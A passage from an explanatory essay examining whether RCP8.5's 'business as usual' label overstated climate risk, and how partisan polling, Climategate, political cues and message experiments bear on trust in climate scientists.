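Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi challenged the scenario in 2017, arguing that its return to coal was "exceptionally unlikely" and questioning whether the world had enough recoverable coal to burn. The argument reached a wide audience only when Hausfather and Peters (2020) urged researchers in *Emissions*, a *Nature* commentary, to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome.

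Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that coal use seemed to have peaked and that current policies would lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100, compared with about 5°C under RCP8.5. They thought presenting RCP8.5 as the expected future could make people defeatist and make climate action look too expensive. Riahi's team had calculated that moving from RCP8.5 to the lowest pathway meant avoiding 87% of the century's carbon dioxide emissions. A lower baseline would leave much less to avoid. Hausfather and Peters also objected to publishing scenarios without even rough probabilities, because readers would then supply their own.

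Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy replied later that year that RCP8.5 was still useful. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium's account of the exchange, they found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the scenario's. Using the International Energy Agency's projections, they expected RCP8.5 to remain the closest match in 2030. By 2050 the projected total fell between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5, but they thought it prudent to plan for RCP8.5 because warming may release carbon dioxide that the projections leave out. They also argued that nobody could call a scenario misleading without future emissions to check it against.

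Their 1% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because cumulative emissions change slowly. If annual emissions have only recently dropped below those in a scenario, the two totals will still be nearly the same. Schwalm's team noted that even the pandemic made no real difference to the match. Hausfather and Peters replied that the projected match relied on very uncertain estimates of emissions from land use, which Schwalm's team expected to rise but which fall in the RCPs. Schwalm's team answered that these emissions had repeatedly failed to peak when projected, and that what matters is how much carbon dioxide is in the air.

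Schwalm's team was right about the period up to about the middle of the century, when the pathways produce similar warming. An engineer who used RCP8.5 to design a bridge for 2040 probably did no harm. Hausfather and Peters had the better case for 2100, and over the past decade emissions have stayed closer to RCP4.5. Schwalm's team was also right that a scenario can't be false, but Hausfather and Peters were objecting to the label "business as usual", which is a prediction and can be false.

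Some climate scientists thought the correction was unimportant or unwise. Gavin Schmidt wrote on RealClimate (2020) that dropping the phrase was fine with him but "just not very substantive". That may be true for a physicist studying how the atmosphere responds to a large forcing, but for an economist who subtracts the damage under one pathway from the damage under another, the choice of baseline can determine most of the answer. Mann (2020) complained in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* that a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed dismissing the need for rapid cuts had relied on an earlier version of Hausfather's argument. The argument's appeal to opponents of climate policy had no bearing on whether it was correct.

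### An inflated probability that nobody stated

Suppose a coastal town's levee has a 60% chance of failing by 2100 under RCP8.5 and a 20% chance under current policies. A researcher reports "a 60% chance of failure under business as usual". Her figure is correct for RCP8.5, and she hasn't said how likely that scenario is. But a councillor who takes "business as usual" to mean that current policies continue will believe the levee will probably fail.

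To work out the real risk from the 60% figure, the councillor needs to know how likely the scenario is. If RCP8.5 has a 5% chance and the world otherwise follows current policies, the levee has a 22% chance of failing (0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 20%). The researcher left out the 5% and called the scenario "business as usual", which implied a probability close to 100% and nearly tripled the risk in the councillor's mind.

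Expert estimates of RCP8.5's likelihood vary enormously. Schwalm's team cited a 2018 study that gave a 35% chance of emissions exceeding RCP8.5's by the end of the century. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* uses newer probabilistic projections and puts the chance of exceeding the 2100 emissions in SSP5-8.5, which replaced RCP8.5 in 2017, at well below 1%. For the levee, a 35% chance of RCP8.5 would give a 34% risk of failure, and a 1% chance would give about 20%. Both results are far below 60%, so either estimate would have served the councillor better than none.

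The council would hear the same sentence whether the researcher chose the label to alarm them or copied it from other papers and believed it.

### Warming under current policies

In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model, so differences between the results come from the scenarios alone. The last column gives the 5th to 95th percentile range, which reflects uncertainty about how the climate would respond to each set of emissions.

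| Scenario | Main assumption | Warming in 2100 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 (2011) | No climate policy, very high coal use | 4.9°C | 3.7–6.5°C |
| SSP5-8.5 (2017) | No climate policy, rapid growth on fossil fuels | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
| High (2026) | Governments roll back current policies | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
| Medium (2026) | Governments freeze policies as of 2025 | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |

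Climate Action Tracker, which analyses governments' policies, gives a slightly lower figure of 2.6°C for the world's current path. Its estimate in 2015 was 3.6°C.

Climate policy and clean energy explain only part of the gap between the old worst case and the current path. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that the no-policy scenarios in the literature averaged about 3.5°C of warming, roughly 0.7°C above the current path. That leaves about 1°C of the 1.7°C gap between SSP5-8.5 and current policies as warming that was never likely. Chris Smith, who helped design the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was a plausible future in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future". This is defensible, since a scenario can be plausible without being likely. But *How different are RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 climate change impacts?*, a 2026 newsletter by a researcher in the debate,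 calls it revisionist history to claim that climate policy is the main reason RCP8.5 is implausible. The 0.7°C estimate supports a milder version of that complaint.

The High and Medium scenarios are two of seven that climate modellers are now using for the next IPCC assessment. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, write that emissions as high as SSP5-8.5's "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent trends. Keywan Riahi, who led the team that wrote RCP8.5, is a co-author. Emissions in the new High scenario are meant to be "as high as plausible", and total about half of SSP5-8.5's between 2024 and 2100. Even in the lowest scenarios, warming now passes 1.5°C before any return to that level, because emissions did not fall after 2020 as the earlier low scenarios had assumed.

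The new scenarios also have plainer names and no longer include a world without climate policy, so nobody can mistake one of them for "business as usual" in the old way. But Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities, explaining that these require subjective judgements on which researchers disagree. They expect the scenarios at the edges to be less likely than those in the middle. They define "plausible" as having a non-negligible likelihood, though readers will disagree about whether that means 1% or 20%.

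Readers may therefore keep supplying their own. In September 2026, Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells wrote in the *New York Times* that a new round of "forecasts" from climate scientists was "pretty alarming". Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has criticized the use of RCP8.5 for years, often with Ritchie, replied in *Fool Us Once* (2026) that these were not forecasts. He accused the two of smuggling RCP8.5 back into the debate. Pielke is right that "forecasts" was the wrong word, and the mistake is surprising from Hausfather, who had spent years explaining the difference between scenarios and forecasts.

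Extreme warming remains possible even with a lower central estimate. If policies stay as they are, the range in the table leaves about a 5% chance of more than 3.9°C by 2100, because the climate may be more sensitive than expected. Hausfather puts the chance of passing 4°C by 2150 at one in four. Research on how crops or ice sheets behave in a 4°C world is therefore still useful, whichever emissions scenario it used. The Center for Progressive Reform's *RCP 8.5 Is Fine, Actually* defends the scenario on similar grounds, conceding that such high emissions are unlikely but arguing that it remains important for modelling local effects. The harm from such warming would be serious enough to justify caution at these odds, without calling RCP8.5 likely.

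### Alarm, convenience and habit

Critics have suspected that scientists used RCP8.5 to frighten people. The best evidence of that would be an admission like Fauci's, or private emails giving a lower figure than the public one. Pielke offers an explanation that doesn't depend on such evidence, writing that misuse of the scenario "started early and snowballed" because nobody corrected mistakes that were easy to correct.

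In the early years, many researchers probably believed what they were implying. When RCP8.5 appeared, global emissions had risen 30% in a decade and coal use nearly 50%, while clean energy was still expensive in most countries. According to Skeptical Science, a common view at the time was that the world was heading for about 4°C of warming. It also quotes a 2008 paper in which Pielke, later a critic of RCP8.5, and his coauthors criticized scenarios for assuming that economies would shed carbon without any policy, an assumption they called "optimistic at best and unachievable at worst". There were also dissenters, such as Jesse Ausubel. Pielke (2026), in *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?*, credits him with identifying the flawed assumptions as early as 1995, by pointing out that the world's energy supply had been getting less carbon-intensive since 1900.

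Researchers also had a technical reason to prefer the highest scenario. Climate models reproduce the year-to-year variation in weather, so modellers have to average many runs to see a small effect of warming. The random variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so if a stronger scenario doubles the effect, a modeller needs only a quarter as many runs to detect it, which saves a lot of computing time. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium notes that scenario developers deliberately included strong forcings because they test climate models better. A researcher could choose RCP8.5 for this technical reason, without thinking about the public, but the paper would still describe the worst case.

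Researchers then kept using RCP8.5 out of habit and because the scenarios that replaced the RCPs were slow to arrive. The new scenarios took from 2015 to 2020 to go from energy modellers to final climate runs, and studies of the damage came later still. A scientist writing in 2021 might have had only the old scenarios to work with, and using the same pathway made it easiest to compare her results with earlier ones.

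Convenience and habit explain most of the scenario's use, but they don't excuse calling it "business as usual", since "a very high emissions scenario" is just as easy to write. Before 2017 a researcher could claim not to know the label was misleading. After the *Nature* commentary in 2020 that was much harder for a climate specialist, though perhaps not for a marine biologist. Motives may have mattered most in keeping the label in use. Scientists tend to check a surprising result more carefully when it weakens their argument than when it strengthens it, and few people who were worried about climate change had a reason to look for this mistake. This bias in what people correct can lead a whole field to overstate the risk without any researcher deciding to exaggerate.

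### The executive order and other political uses

In 2023 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank opposed to climate policy, published Project 2025, a plan for a second Trump term. It proposed that the Environmental Protection Agency stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios, including those based on RCP8.5" from the first day of that term.

In May 2025 the White House issued an executive order called "Restoring gold-standard science". The order said the previous government had used science "in a highly misleading manner", and one of its examples was federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 to study a "higher" warming scenario. It described RCP8.5 as a worst case based on highly unlikely assumptions, such as burning more coal than the world can recover, and said scientists had warned that "presenting RCP 8.5 as a likely outcome is misleading".

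Most of that description is accurate. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi had made the point about coal, and Hausfather and Peters had given the warning. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the work on the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues a year later that RCP8.5 is "not a likely outcome" and never was. But the order doesn't show that the agencies misled anyone. The order itself describes them as calling the scenario "higher", which it was, and the scientists had objected to people calling it likely. An agency that plans for floods should study a high case as long as it labels the case as high.

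Trump's post in May 2026 was much less accurate. He presented the retirement of RCP8.5 as an admission by the IPCC that its projections were wrong, and the *New York Post*, the Daily Caller and other outlets repeated the claim that the IPCC had made the change. The IPCC replied that it does not own the scenarios or do its own research. Van Vuuren described RCP8.5 as a "low-probability, high-risk scenario" and said "it was always meant like that". The people who built the scenario did mean it that way, but his description leaves out the many papers that presented it as something else.

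Hausfather and colleagues found it ironic that Trump mocked high-emissions scenarios while his administration restricted clean energy and ordered old coal plants to stay open. Those policies push the world towards the new High scenario. The researchers also repeated a point Hausfather and Peters made in 2020, that the need to limit warming "does not depend on having a 5C counterpoint".

Like Trump's speech to the UN, these attacks don't show how much trust scientists lost, and most voters have probably never heard of RCP8.5. The documented harm is that critics had a real error to point to. Simon had to rely on words Schneider never said, whereas the White House could cite climate scientists' own criticism of their field. If researchers had dropped the label soon after 2011, the order would have lacked one of its better examples.

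The case for cutting emissions to net zero doesn't depend on RCP8.5. Carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet until net emissions reach about zero, whether they started from a high path or a moderate one, and on current policies the world would be 2.9°C warmer by 2100 and still heating up. Some critics have concluded otherwise from the correction. In June 2026, a guest writer on the climate-sceptic blog Watts Up With That? credited the IPCC with abandoning the scenario and declared in *The Justification for Net Zero Has Vanished with the Demise of RCP8.5* (2026) that Britain no longer had any reason to cut its emissions to net zero.

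## How belief in climate change split by party in the United States

In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans told the polling company Gallup that pollution from human activities was the main cause of global warming. By March 2026 the Democratic share had risen to 90% and the Republican share had fallen to 28%, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* The gap between the parties had grown from 20 points to 62.

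Exaggerated warnings may have contributed to this partisan split. Republicans may have stopped trusting forecasters whose predictions failed. But Democrats heard the same forecasts, and researchers have proposed other explanations. Voters may take their views from politicians, campaigns against climate science may have misled them, or conservatives may resist the science because they dislike the policies usually proposed in response.

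### The polling record

Since 1997 Gallup has also asked whether the news exaggerates the seriousness of global warming, underestimates it or gets it right. In 2006, 30% of Americans said the news exaggerates. Roll Call's *Most Consider Global Warming Accounts are Exaggerated* (2014) reported that the figure had been at least 40% since 2009, a level it had never reached before. It dropped to about a third in 2016–18, was back at 41% in 2025 and fell to 32% in 2026. Republicans and Democrats now give almost opposite answers. In 2026, 71% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats said the news exaggerates the problem, while 14% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats said the news underestimates it.

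Most Republicans therefore think they have heard exaggeration, but this doesn't show that it changed their minds. Someone who has decided, for any reason, that people aren't warming the planet will find most news about it exaggerated. Poll answers can also change when the forecasts haven't. The share of Republicans who said the news exaggerates was down 7 points from 2025. Gallup suggests that the Trump administration's reversal of climate policy may explain why more Americans now think the news understates the problem.

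Answers to other questions show which party's views changed. Most of the figures below are from Gallup. The 2001 figures on whether the effects of warming have begun come from *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, and those on whether climate change is a major threat come from the Pew Research Center.

| Belief | Period | Democrats | Republicans | Growth of the gap | Part due to Democrats |
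|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity is the main cause | 2001 to 2026 | 72% to 90% | 52% to 28% | 42 points | 18 points |
| The effects have already begun | 2001 to 2026 | 60% to 82% | about 50% to 28% | 44 points | 22 points |
| Worry "a great deal" | 2009–16 average to average since 2017 | 49% to 69% | 15% to 11% | 24 points | 20 points |
| Climate change is a major threat | Decade to 2022 | 58% to 78% | about 23% throughout | 20 points | 20 points |

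Both parties' views shifted a lot on the two questions of fact. On worry and threat, nearly all of the recent growth in the gap comes from Democrats becoming more alarmed, which a loss of trust among Republicans can't explain.

The gap remains wide on newer questions. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026), 68% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said climate change was doing a great deal or quite a bit of harm to people in the country. Every time Pew has asked since 2018 whether the federal government does too little about climate change, the parties have differed by at least 51 points. They are closer on whether the planet is warming at all. In Muhlenberg College's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025), 94% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans saw solid evidence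 of rising temperatures. Overall, 77% did, the highest share since the survey began in 2008.

These percentages don't measure how many individuals changed their minds, because people also change parties. Suppose a party has 100 voters and 50 of them believe that people are warming the planet. If 20 believers leave for the other party, the share of believers falls to 30 out of 80, or 38%, even though nobody's belief has changed.

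### When the warnings came

Research found little difference between Democrats' and Republicans' beliefs about climate change before governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, in 1997. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula cite this research in *Unbalanced*, an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank. In Gallup's polls, the gap between the parties in the share who worried a great deal about climate change grew from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017.

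Several of the best-known warnings came too early or too late to fit this pattern easily. In 1982 Mostafa Tolba predicted devastation by 2000, and in 1989 Schneider spoke of "scary scenarios", but the parties still largely agreed in the mid-1990s. The "12 years" slogan dates from 2018, after the gap in worry had reached 49 points. RCP8.5, the scenario researchers called "business as usual", did not exist until around 2011. Gore's film came out in 2006, while the gap was widening, but the effect of its warnings would be hard to separate from the effect of hearing them from a former Democratic vice-president.

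A forecast may damage trust most when its deadline passes, though, and Tolba's passed in 2000, near the start of the split. Differences by age also give this idea some support. In Pew's 2026 survey, 57% of Republicans aged 50 and over said climate change was harming the country only a little or not at all, while 68% of those under 30 said it was doing at least some harm. Older Republicans have lived through more failed forecasts, but they have also spent more years hearing their party's politicians argue about climate change, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

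### Climategate and trust in scientists

In November 2009, emails and other documents from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia in Britain appeared online after someone hacked a university server. Critics called it "Climategate" and said the emails showed scientists changing their results to make warming look worse. In the most notorious exchange, Phil Jones, who directed the university's climate research unit, described a "trick" to "hide the decline" in some tree-ring records. Jones and Michael Mann, one of his correspondents, said critics had taken the words out of context, and later investigations cleared both men.

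Climategate is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how a sudden accusation of exaggeration affects trust in scientists. Such an accusation can reduce trust even if it is false.

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) compared a survey of 2,164 Americans in autumn 2008 with one of 1,001 around New Year 2010. The share who trusted scientists as a source of information about global warming fell by 9 points to 74%, and the share who thought warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%.

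Only 29% of the second group had heard of the emails. About a quarter of all Americans had followed the story at least a little, and 53% of those, or about 13% of the public, said it had made them trust climate scientists less. Among people who followed it, 80% of conservatives and 9% of liberals said they had lost trust. The best predictor of lost trust was an individualist outlook, which usually goes with opposition to government action on climate, followed by conservative ideology. Leiserowitz and colleagues compare the affair to a Rorschach test, because people's reactions revealed as much about them as about the emails.

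These answers probably overstate the emails' effect. Conservatives who already distrusted climate scientists had an easy reason to say the story had lowered their trust, and only about 240 people in the sample had followed it. The emails also can't have started the national decline, since Gallup and others had recorded falling belief months before the leak. Unemployment had risen from 6.6% to 10% between the two surveys, and the second followed an unusually cold and snowy December. In Britain, the share of people who thought the climate was changing fell from 91% in 2005 to 78% in 2010. *A Closer Look at Climate Change Skepticism* reports that the psychologist Nick Pidgeon, who found the decline, blamed fatigue with the issue, the financial crisis and sceptical campaigners.

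Researchers at Stanford found much less damage to trust. The psychologist Jon Krosnick's early analysis, summarized on Big Think, found that trust in climate scientists was 70% after the leak, compared with 68% in 2008. In a June 2010 survey described in Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists*, about a third of Americans remembered hearing of Climategate, but 71% of those couldn't recall any details about the emails. Only 9% of Americans said the affair showed that climate scientists should not be trusted. The two teams worded their questions differently, so national trust could have fallen by as much as 9 points or not at all.

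The shock had no visible lasting effect on the country as a whole. Public curiosity faded fast. Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014) found that Google searches for "climategate" halved every six days, a rate that would leave only about 3% of them after a month. Searches don't measure opinion, as Carbon Brief's *What Google searches can and can’t reveal about climate skepticism* warns, and survey results are more mixed. By May 2011 belief in warming had recovered half of its 14-point fall, but trust in scientists, at 76%, had barely risen. In Stanford's longer series, trust in what scientists say about the environment was 72% in 2006 and 74% in 2020. A lasting national decline is therefore unlikely, although a steady average could hide a fall among Republicans offset by a rise among Democrats.

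### Signals from politicians

Most people never read a climate study, so many rely on politicians to tell them which side of the issue is theirs. Political scientists call these signals elite cues. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes them as shortcuts that voters may follow with little regard for accuracy. Cues can also repel people, so a Republican who hears Democratic leaders demand climate action may conclude that doubting climate change is the Republican position.

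Merkley and Stecula tested this second effect in *Party Cues in the News* (2020). They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986. They used software to count how often politicians from each party appeared in climate news and to identify the positions they took. Republican scepticism tended to rise after Democrats' messages became more common.

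Democratic politicians supplied most of the cues. At times they appeared in more than half of climate stories, and since the 1990s at least 90% of their messages supported climate science or emissions cuts. Gore alone appeared in nearly a quarter of network television reports on climate change in 2007 and more than half of those on Fox News. Republicans appeared less often, and their messages were mixed. During George W. Bush's presidency, fewer than 20% of their statements cast doubt on the science, but by Obama's second term more than 40% opposed either the science or policies to cut emissions.

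Two trends can move together without one causing the other. Democrats talk about climate change most when they are trying to pass a law, as in 2009, when the House of Representatives approved a major climate bill. Republicans may have been reacting to the bill. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science became more sceptical of it. The recruits weren't a representative sample, and one message in a survey is a poor substitute for years of news. Still, the experiment is evidence that Democrats' endorsement of the science can make Republicans more sceptical even when it includes no exaggerated forecast.

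Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compares doubts about climate change with doubts about evolution. American conservatives are more likely than liberals to doubt both, but politicians argue far more about climate change. Conservatives who followed the news closely were more sceptical than other conservatives about climate change, but not about evolution. They would also have heard more alarming forecasts, so this result alone can't show whether politicians or the forecasts made them more sceptical. Tesler also found that conservatives' doubts about climate change varied with political rhetoric over time, between countries and in an experiment, which strengthens the case that politicians influenced those doubts.

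Scientists can lose trust by taking a political side, even without exaggerating any risk. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports an experiment on the journal's endorsement of Joe Biden. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement rated American scientists as less informed and more biased than other Trump supporters did. The endorsement did much more damage to *Nature*'s own reputation.

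### Campaigns against climate science

Merkley and Stecula wrote partly in reply to the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, whose book *Merchants of Doubt* attributes climate denial to a long campaign by conservative think tanks, industry groups and contrarian scientists. Oreskes and Conway argue that journalists helped the campaign by giving both sides equal space.

Merkley and Stecula looked for that campaign in the news and found less of it than this account had led them to expect. Between 1984 and 2014, people and organizations they classed as denialist appeared in no more than 25% of climate articles. Industry groups appeared more often over time, but only 16% of their messages denied the science, and most of those came around the Kyoto negotiations. Stories that emphasized scientific uncertainty fell from nearly 45% of coverage in 1997 to about 10% in 2014. Because the parties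 kept moving apart while these messages became rarer, the campaign's direct effect on newspaper readers probably can't explain most of the split.

Merkley and Stecula accept that it could have worked indirectly, by influencing Republican politicians, whose supporters would then have heard the message from people they trusted. Republicans in Congress did move a long way. CleanTechnica's *US Climate Change Denial & Polarization Inflated By Conservative Media Bias* quotes a study that describes a once modest gap between the parties on environmental votes as now a "chasm". Fox News also disputed the scientific consensus much more often than other outlets, frequently without quoting any established sceptic, so counting quotes from sceptics understates how much doubt its viewers heard.

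Campaigners also helped make Climategate a scandal. Few Americans would have seen a private email about tree rings if sceptical websites hadn't publicized it.

### Dislike of the remedies

Republicans may resist climate science because they dislike the proposed solutions to climate change. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested this in four studies. In one experiment, described in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then about a policy to deal with it. When the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, 22% of Republicans said they believed temperatures would rise by at least that much. When it relied on the free market and green technology, 55% did. Democrats' belief was the same in both cases.

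Liberals reacted similarly to a problem whose remedy they disliked. After reading that looser gun laws would help against violent break-ins, supporters of gun control played down how common the break-ins were.

All the participants in the climate experiment read the same forecast, so exaggeration can't explain the difference between the two groups of Republicans. But the experiments were small, with 120 to 188 people each. If 50 of the participants were Republicans, split evenly between the two policies, the 33-point difference would have a margin of error of about 25 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 8 to 58 points.

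Solution aversion is also harder to detect outside an experiment. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that Republicans who believed more strongly in climate change were much more likely to support a climate policy. This could be because opposing the policy weakened their belief, as solution aversion predicts, or because doubting the science weakened their support for the policy.

Exaggeration could make solution aversion worse, because a more frightening climate forecast implies higher taxes and stricter rules. A conservative who dislikes those remedies has more reason to reject the forecast, even if he has never caught a climate scientist exaggerating.

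### Politics and trust in other countries

If exaggerated warnings were enough to turn conservatives against scientists, this should have happened in most countries, because the IPCC's reports and the headlines about them reached the whole world. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people conducted between November 2022 and August 2023. The survey combined ratings of scientists' competence, honesty, goodwill and openness into a trust score from 1 to 5. The average was 3.62, and no country had low trust overall.

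Cologna and colleagues found no credible link between trust in scientists and where people placed themselves on a left–right scale in 41 of the countries, and none with a liberal–conservative scale in 48. Right-leaning people trusted scientists less in several European and North American countries, but more in some countries in Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa. In the United States, liberals trusted scientists more than conservatives did, but there was no difference between left and right. The researchers suggest that the attitudes of party leaders may explain this variation better than people's own ideology does.

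The survey asked about scientists in general, and trust in climate scientists may follow politics more closely, as belief in climate change does. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, a study of more than 51,000 people in 60 countries, found that liberals believed in climate change more than conservatives by 0.29 standard deviations. If beliefs in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen liberal would believe more strongly than a randomly chosen conservative about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. The average gap across these countries is small, and something about American politics must have made it much larger in the United States.

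### How much of the split exaggeration could explain

Gallup's question about the cause of warming gives a rough upper limit on how much of the split exaggeration could explain. The gap between the parties grew by 42 points from 2001 to 2026, and 18 of those points came from Democrats becoming more convinced that human activity is the cause. If exaggeration widened the gap only by reducing Republicans' trust in scientists, it could explain at most the other 24 points, or 57% of the growth. It would explain that much only if party leaders, campaigners, unpopular policies and voters switching parties had contributed nothing.

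Exaggeration probably explains a much smaller share of the split. Even Climategate, in which critics directly accused scientists of exaggerating warming, mostly affected people who already leaned towards doubt, and researchers disagree about whether it lowered national trust at all. By contrast, experimenters have made Republicans more sceptical by changing only the messenger or the proposed remedy. Nobody has directly measured exaggeration's effect on the split, and experiments that vary the warning itself are a better way to look for it than old polls.

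Exaggeration may also have contributed by giving politicians mistakes to cite. Senator Bond could read Gore's words back to him, and Trump could tell the United Nations about a forecast that had failed. Republicans who heard about these mistakes from their own leaders received both an elite cue and a reason for distrust, so the two explanations overlap.

Frightening forecasts could also have widened the split by persuading Democrats. The gap in worry grew by 24 points after 2016, and 20 of those points came from Democrats becoming more worried, though the evidence and their dislike of Trump may each explain some of that increase. An exaggerated warning that Democrats believed and Republicans ignored would have pushed the parties further apart without reducing trust in scientists.

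## Experiments on frightening and overconfident warnings

A randomized experiment can isolate the effect of one kind of warning. Polls can't, because they record what people believe after years of hearing scientists, politicians and campaigners all at once. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read a frightening message, a milder one or one about something else, and then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups are large and their answers differ, the messages are the likely cause.

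Psychologists have run many experiments on climate warnings, and campaigners have begun to test warnings about AI. Most of these experiments vary how frightening a message is or how certain it sounds. Exaggerating a probability usually makes a message both scarier and more confident, so the results are relevant to exaggeration. They are only indirect evidence, though, because a true message can also be frightening, and a speaker can be confident that a risk is 1%.

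### Belief in a just world

*Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), a paper by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer of the University of California, Berkeley, is a major source of the idea that frightening climate warnings backfire. In their theory, people want to see the world as fair and orderly. A disaster that will hurt children who did nothing to cause it threatens that view, and people can protect the view by denying the disaster.

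Feinberg and Willer measured how strongly 97 Berkeley undergraduates believed in a just world by asking how far they agreed with statements such as "justice always prevails over injustice". The students then read a news article that opened with data from the IPCC. For half of them, the article ended by describing apocalyptic consequences, and for the other half, technologies that might cut emissions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, students became more sceptical about global warming after reading the apocalyptic ending, especially if they believed strongly in a just world. Strong believers who read the hopeful ending were less sceptical.

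Another 45 volunteers, recruited through Craigslist, watched two videos by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. One showed a train speeding towards a small girl. Beforehand, half the volunteers had unscrambled phrases such as "prevails justice always", an exercise intended to strengthen their belief in a just world. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reported that this half's scepticism was 29% higher than the other half's, and that they were less willing to reduce their carbon footprints.

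Neither experiment isolates the effect of fear. In one, the frightening article also lacked solutions, so the students may have been reacting to that. In the other, the volunteers all watched the same videos. Neither experiment had a group that received no warning, so they can't show that a warning did worse than no warning.

The samples were also very small. An experiment that splits 97 people into two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.57 standard deviations. At that size, a random reader of the frightening ending would be more sceptical than a random reader of the hopeful one about two times in three. With 45 people, the difference would have to be over 0.8 standard deviations. Messages rarely change people that much. Two reviews cited in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* estimated that telling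 people about the scientific consensus shifts most climate attitudes by around 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 3,100 people.

Feinberg and Willer came to share this concern. With two colleagues, they called their original studies "underpowered" and proposed replications with 6,860 people in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021). They also co-wrote *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), which reported five replications of three highly cited climate messages. Those replications, with 3,216 people in all, found limited evidence that the messages are persuasive. That is a good reason to be wary of famous results in this field that come from small samples.

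A 2018 experiment found that a threatening message about climate change made young adults see more risk and want to take part in activism. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, and found neither effect.

### Doom and gloom in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested frightening messages on a far larger scale. They compared 11 approaches suggested by behavioural scientists among 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was "doom and gloom" messaging about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a passage of literature.

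Frightening people had its clearest benefit on social media, where it raised their willingness to share climate information by 12.1% compared with the control group, the largest gain of any approach. They agreed to share a fact about how much eating less meat and dairy reduces emissions, so the result doesn't show that frightening claims themselves spread faster. But it suggests why a campaigner who judges messages by shares might keep choosing scary ones.

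Participants could also have real trees planted by completing up to eight tedious pages of number-checking, one tree per page. Those who had read the frightening message completed fewer pages than the control group. This could mean that the message made them feel helpless, but the approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of time or patience. Some of the reductions remained after the researchers adjusted for time, but Vlasceanu and her colleagues treat that analysis as exploratory, and it can't establish whether despair or boredom was the cause.

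The frightening message in the experiment also seems to have backfired with some participants. It reduced support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was between very low and moderate (up to 65 on a 100-point scale). The average belief was about 86, so most participants were well above that range. A campaigner speaking to supporters might therefore never notice the damage, because her own audience shares the message while the people she most needs to persuade become less supportive of the policies.

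Even so, climate news doesn't always make sceptics less concerned. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* reports an experiment that randomly gave climate sceptics either one of 60 newspaper articles on climate change or an unrelated article. Among the 935 people in the final sample, reading about climate change raised belief in its urgency by 0.23 standard deviations. Their overall attitudes, which included policy support, personal action and donations, moved towards concern by only 0.07 standard deviations.

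Adding alarm to a factual message may also achieve nothing. In the 27-country test, some of the 10,527 participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. Others also read that 88% of surveyed IPCC authors consider climate change a crisis. Both messages improved people's estimates of the scientific consensus and slightly increased their belief in climate change, but neither directly increased support for public action. Adding the crisis statement made no difference, perhaps partly because participants already had a fairly good idea of how many scientists use the word "crisis". They underestimated the share by only 4 points on average, compared with 12 points for the basic consensus. Both messages worked better on people who distrusted climate scientists and on people on the political right, the groups that would be expected to resist if such messages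 backfired.

### How much a better message can gain

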